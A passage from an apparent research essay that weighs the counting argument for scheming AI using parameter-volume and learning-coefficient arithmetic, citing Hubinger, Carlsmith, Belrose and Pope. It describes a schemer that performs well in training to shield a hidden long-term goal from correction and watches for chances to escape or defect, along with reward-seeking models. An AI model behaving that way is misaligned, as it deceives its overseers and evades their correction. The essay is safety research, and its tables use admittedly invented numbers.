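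Three kinds of model could pass these tests. One has the developers' objective built in, another has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it, and the third, the schemer, does what they want as a means to some unrelated long-term goal. Hubinger counts essentially one model of the first kind, several of the second and a huge number of schemers. There are several of the second kind because a model's goal can refer to what the developers want in several ways.

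Hubinger then compares the simplest goal of each kind. A built-in objective and a reliable pointer to the developers' wishes both get more complex as those wishes do, while a schemer's goal can stay as simple as "gold coins over the long term". If the training objective is complicated enough, the schemer is therefore the simplest of the three. Schemers are slower, however, because they need extra reasoning to get from their own goal to the behaviour that training rewards.

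Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone will not produce schemers, because predicting text is a simple objective. Fine-tuning on human feedback has a more complicated objective.

### Would the same count predict memorisation?

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that counting arguments would also predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on everything else. They discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalised to problems it had not seen. There are 100 million possible problems, so about 10^430,000,000 functions give the right answers on those 992, and almost all of them are wrong nearly everywhere else.

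Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to prefer one. The result depends on whether someone divides the possibilities into functions, goals or kinds of goal, and nothing about gradient descent indicates which division to use.

Hubinger replied that their parody counts the wrong things. A count of programs or parameter settings gives a simple function far more weight, because there are many more ways to implement it. In the addition example, a table of 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits. If code for addition takes 1,000 bits and the computer ignores whatever follows it, a long random string is more than 2^13,000 times as likely to start with the addition code as with the table, whatever the strings with the table do on other problems.

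Belrose's later work with Scherlis fits this reply. They compared two image classifiers and found that the one trained to generalise badly had the smaller estimated volume. So counting by volume need not predict memorisation.

But the reply also means that a counting argument for scheming needs evidence that schemers occupy more of weight space. A long list of schemer-like goals is not enough, because those goals could all belong to tiny regions. Neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger measures how much of weight space schemers occupy.

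### Goals and reasoning in the same units

Parameter volume gives a common scale for comparing the number of goals with the amount of reasoning required. The numbers below illustrate the calculation and are not estimates for any real model.

Suppose an aligned model and a schemer have the same training loss over 15 trillion tokens. If the schemer could have any of a billion separate goals, each with a region of parameter space as large as the aligned model's, the choice of goals would add ln 10⁹, or about 21 nats, to the log-odds of scheming. Each extra parameter that the schemer has to keep at a particular value would subtract ½·ln n, or about 15 nats, where n is the number of tokens. Two such parameters would therefore outweigh a billion goals, and five would outweigh the 69 nats from Carlsmith's 2¹⁰⁰ goals.

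The schemer does much better if its goal can vary continuously without changing its behaviour in training. Each free goal parameter then saves the same 15 nats. This is because 15 trillion tokens fix a constrained parameter to about one part in 3.9 million, so leaving it free is like allowing 3.9 million goals instead of one. A hundred free parameters are equivalent to a list of about 10⁶⁵⁹ goals. (The list and the free parameters are two descriptions of the same variety, so adding both to the log-odds would count it twice.)

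Let g be the number of goal parameters that training constrains in the aligned model but leaves free in the schemer. Let r be the number of parameters that the schemer's extra reasoning constrains but the aligned model leaves free. Ignoring the constants, the log-odds in favour of the schemer are

(g − r) · ½ ln n.

The schemer's λ is lower by (g − r)/2, so the ranking favours the schemer if g > r and the aligned model if g < r. In Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' example, the simple but misaligned solution could be a schemer only if g > r.

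If the same data constrain both the reasoning and the goal parameters, more data makes the advantage larger but doesn't reverse it. But different data may constrain each set. Suppose pretraining constrains the reasoning parameters at 15.2 nats each, while 100,000 fine-tuning examples constrain the goal parameters at 5.8 nats each. For the ranking to favour it, the schemer then has to free at least 2.6 goal parameters for every parameter that its reasoning constrains.

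### How free is a schemer's goal?

An aligned model's goal is also free wherever training never tests it. Suppose a goal has 500 parameters and training constrains 100 of them in the aligned model. The other 400 are free in both models, so g is at most 100. Many settings of those 400 parameters could cause behaviour the developers would dislike in new situations, so a region that includes every setting contains models that are aligned only in the situations that training tests. Requiring exactly the intended values would make the aligned region much smaller, but a fair comparison would then have to fix the schemer's goal just as precisely.

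*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which introduced the mouse-and-cheese environment, studies goals that earn similar reward in training but lead to different behaviour later. It shows that a model can learn such a goal when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when training approximately minimises regret in the worst environment. Worst-case training would presumably constrain more of an honest model's goal, because it gives full weight to situations that contribute little to the average. But a schemer that recognised these situations as training could pass with any long-term goal. More thorough testing would remove non-scheming models with the wrong goal, but would also increase g. Hubinger's assumption of thorough testing therefore favours schemers.

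A schemer's goal can't be completely unconstrained either, because some goals would not motivate scheming. If only one setting in a million did, this constraint would reduce log volume by about 14 nats, which is less than the reduction from constraining one parameter. The reduction would be much larger if caring about the distant future required dozens of parameters to have particular values.

The goal may also affect the model's outputs slightly. If changing one goal parameter by a typical amount under the prior raises the loss by a millionth of a nat per token, and the loss is quadratic, the parameter still carries a penalty of about 8.6 nats over 15 trillion tokens. The schemer's advantage from that parameter is then only 6.6 nats instead of 15.2. A goal can therefore be hard to detect from behaviour and still carry a substantial penalty.

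Free parameters can also weaken the motive for scheming. In the most common account, a schemer performs well so that training won't change its goal. Hubinger says that once a model is scheming, its goal no longer affects its performance, so only regularisation, such as weight decay, would push gradient descent to change it. Carlsmith, who first heard the objection from Katja Grace, says the goal might then "float around". The training data doesn't hold a free parameter in place. A model that expected its goal to drift would have less to gain from protecting it, so fewer goals would motivate scheming. Some goals might still motivate it despite drift, such as wanting AI systems in general to have power, but these are more specific, as Carlsmith points out, so they leave fewer parameters free.

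Belrose and Pope question whether a network has a separate goal that could be varied. They expect networks to learn many context-dependent habits, and they regard a goal as a description of the resulting behaviour. If the same parameters encode a model's goals and its skills, changing them would usually hurt performance, so g could be close to zero. The formula would still apply, but a large number of possible goals would no longer be evidence of many free parameters.

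### What does the extra reasoning cost?

Hubinger answers that the reasoning takes computation but adds no complexity to the weights. A schemer can work out what its developers want while it runs, using knowledge that any capable model has. Language models already need to know a lot about machine learning to predict research papers, and a model that acts in the world needs to plan. If the aligned model uses the same knowledge and planning ability for its ordinary work, the parameters that implement them are constrained in both models and r is small.

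Sharing the machinery does not make r zero, because something in the weights still has to connect the long-term goal to the planning, and the planning to every answer the model gives in training. Carlsmith adds that the model has to work out that good performance serves the goal and check for opportunities to escape or defect. A model that can plan doesn't necessarily do these things reliably on every input, and making it do so may constrain more parameters.

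Elliott and colleagues describe how r could be negative. An agent trained in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each, or a general habit of gaining resources and control. The general habit may be simpler to represent, so the posterior could favour it even if its regret is higher. They don't test this, and a habit of gaining control is not the same as scheming, but the example suggests that more strategic behaviour doesn't always take more parameters.

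The extra reasoning may also raise the loss, for instance by using computation that the network needs for its task. If g exceeds r by 500, the schemer gains about 7,600 nats from its lower λ. Over 15 trillion tokens, an increase of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token would cancel this gain, provided it lasted throughout training. Over 100,000 fine-tuning examples, the same difference in λ gives a gain of about 2,900 nats, which an increase of 0.029 nats per example would cancel. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure.

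The loss could also favour the schemer. Hubinger argues that a schemer acts on everything it knows about what training rewards, while a model with a slightly wrong pointer to the developers' wishes keeps making mistakes until training corrects it. A simpler goal also leaves more parameters for other tasks, which can improve performance. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason why simplicity would matter. At 15 trillion tokens, the ranking favours using a spare parameter over leaving it free if using it lowers the loss by more than about 10⁻¹² nats per token, so training would probably put the schemer's spare parameters to use.

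### Models that seek reward

A model whose final goal is reward within the episode also performs well because it understands how training works. It has to work out what will earn reward but doesn't have to plan for power after the episode, so its reasoning may constrain fewer parameters than a schemer's. However, its goal can vary less, because the goal has to identify reward correctly.

Hubinger thinks a reward seeker's goal could be hard to specify. "Reward" might mean the output of a mathematical function, the contents of some transistors or what the developers intended. Training doesn't determine which of these the model seeks until it includes cases where they differ. A reward seeker, like an aligned model, can therefore have goal parameters that remain free because training hasn't tested them.

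The numbers in the next table are invented. Training constrains 100 goal parameters in the aligned model, 40 in the reward seeker and 10 in the schemer. Each model's total also includes the parameters constrained for its extra reasoning. If the losses are equal, the ranking favours the model with the lowest total.

| Extra reasoning parameters | Aligned | Reward seeker | Schemer | Winner and lead over the next model |
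|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 10 | Schemer, by 455 nats |
| 20 for the reward seeker, 60 for the schemer | 100 | 60 | 70 | Reward seeker, by 152 nats |
| 80 for the reward seeker, 150 for the schemer | 100 | 120 | 160 | Aligned model, by 303 nats |

Any of the three can rank first, depending on what resources reasoning requires. The first row corresponds to Hubinger's view that the required resource is computation.

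Equal loss is an especially doubtful assumption here, because the reward may not match what the developers want. Elliott and colleagues give the example of reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning and may learn to score longer answers higher. A model whose goal is to be helpful will sometimes give a short answer and lose reward, while a reward seeker or a schemer can give the long one. If the helpful model loses 0.001 of reward per episode, the loss adds up to 1,000 nats over a million episodes in their theory. At that number of episodes, 145 constrained parameters carry the same penalty. Better feedback could therefore matter more than any difference in λ.

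### The missing measurement

No one has measured the learning coefficients of two models known to differ only in their goals. The closest case may be the mouse, whose corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies had estimated coefficients of 126 and 329, but those policies also differed in regret, and neither involved scheming.

EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed their volume estimator, tried it on language models that had been deliberately misaligned for a benchmark called POSER. The group thought models that do a lot of strategic reasoning might be more sensitive to changes in their weights and so have smaller volumes. The misaligned models were slightly less sensitive on average, but the difference was too unreliable to identify them well. When the group added large amounts of noise to the activations instead of the weights, the misaligned models changed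 more than the aligned ones.

This is weak evidence about g and r. The estimator mostly misses the flattest directions, which are the ones a free goal would add. Also, if some of the prompts bring out the misaligned behaviour, changing the goal changes the answers to them, so goal parameters that are free in training would look constrained. A test of the ranking would have to measure volume only on inputs like those in training. EleutherAI has no current plans to continue this work.

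A suitable pair of models may also be hard to produce. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to find fine-tuned models with similarly low loss but different degrees of misalignment by varying the learning schedule. In one example, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell, whichever schedule they used. The largest differences between runs shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that these differences were mostly noise. The runs may have ended in the same region, or in different regions that were equally misaligned.

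Researchers could begin with g alone by training several schemers from the same base model, each with a different hidden goal but the same behaviour in training. They could then measure the training loss along straight and curved paths between the models' weights. If the loss stayed level, the goal could vary freely along those paths. To estimate r, they would need an aligned model with the same skills and training loss, so that any remaining difference came from the schemer's extra reasoning.
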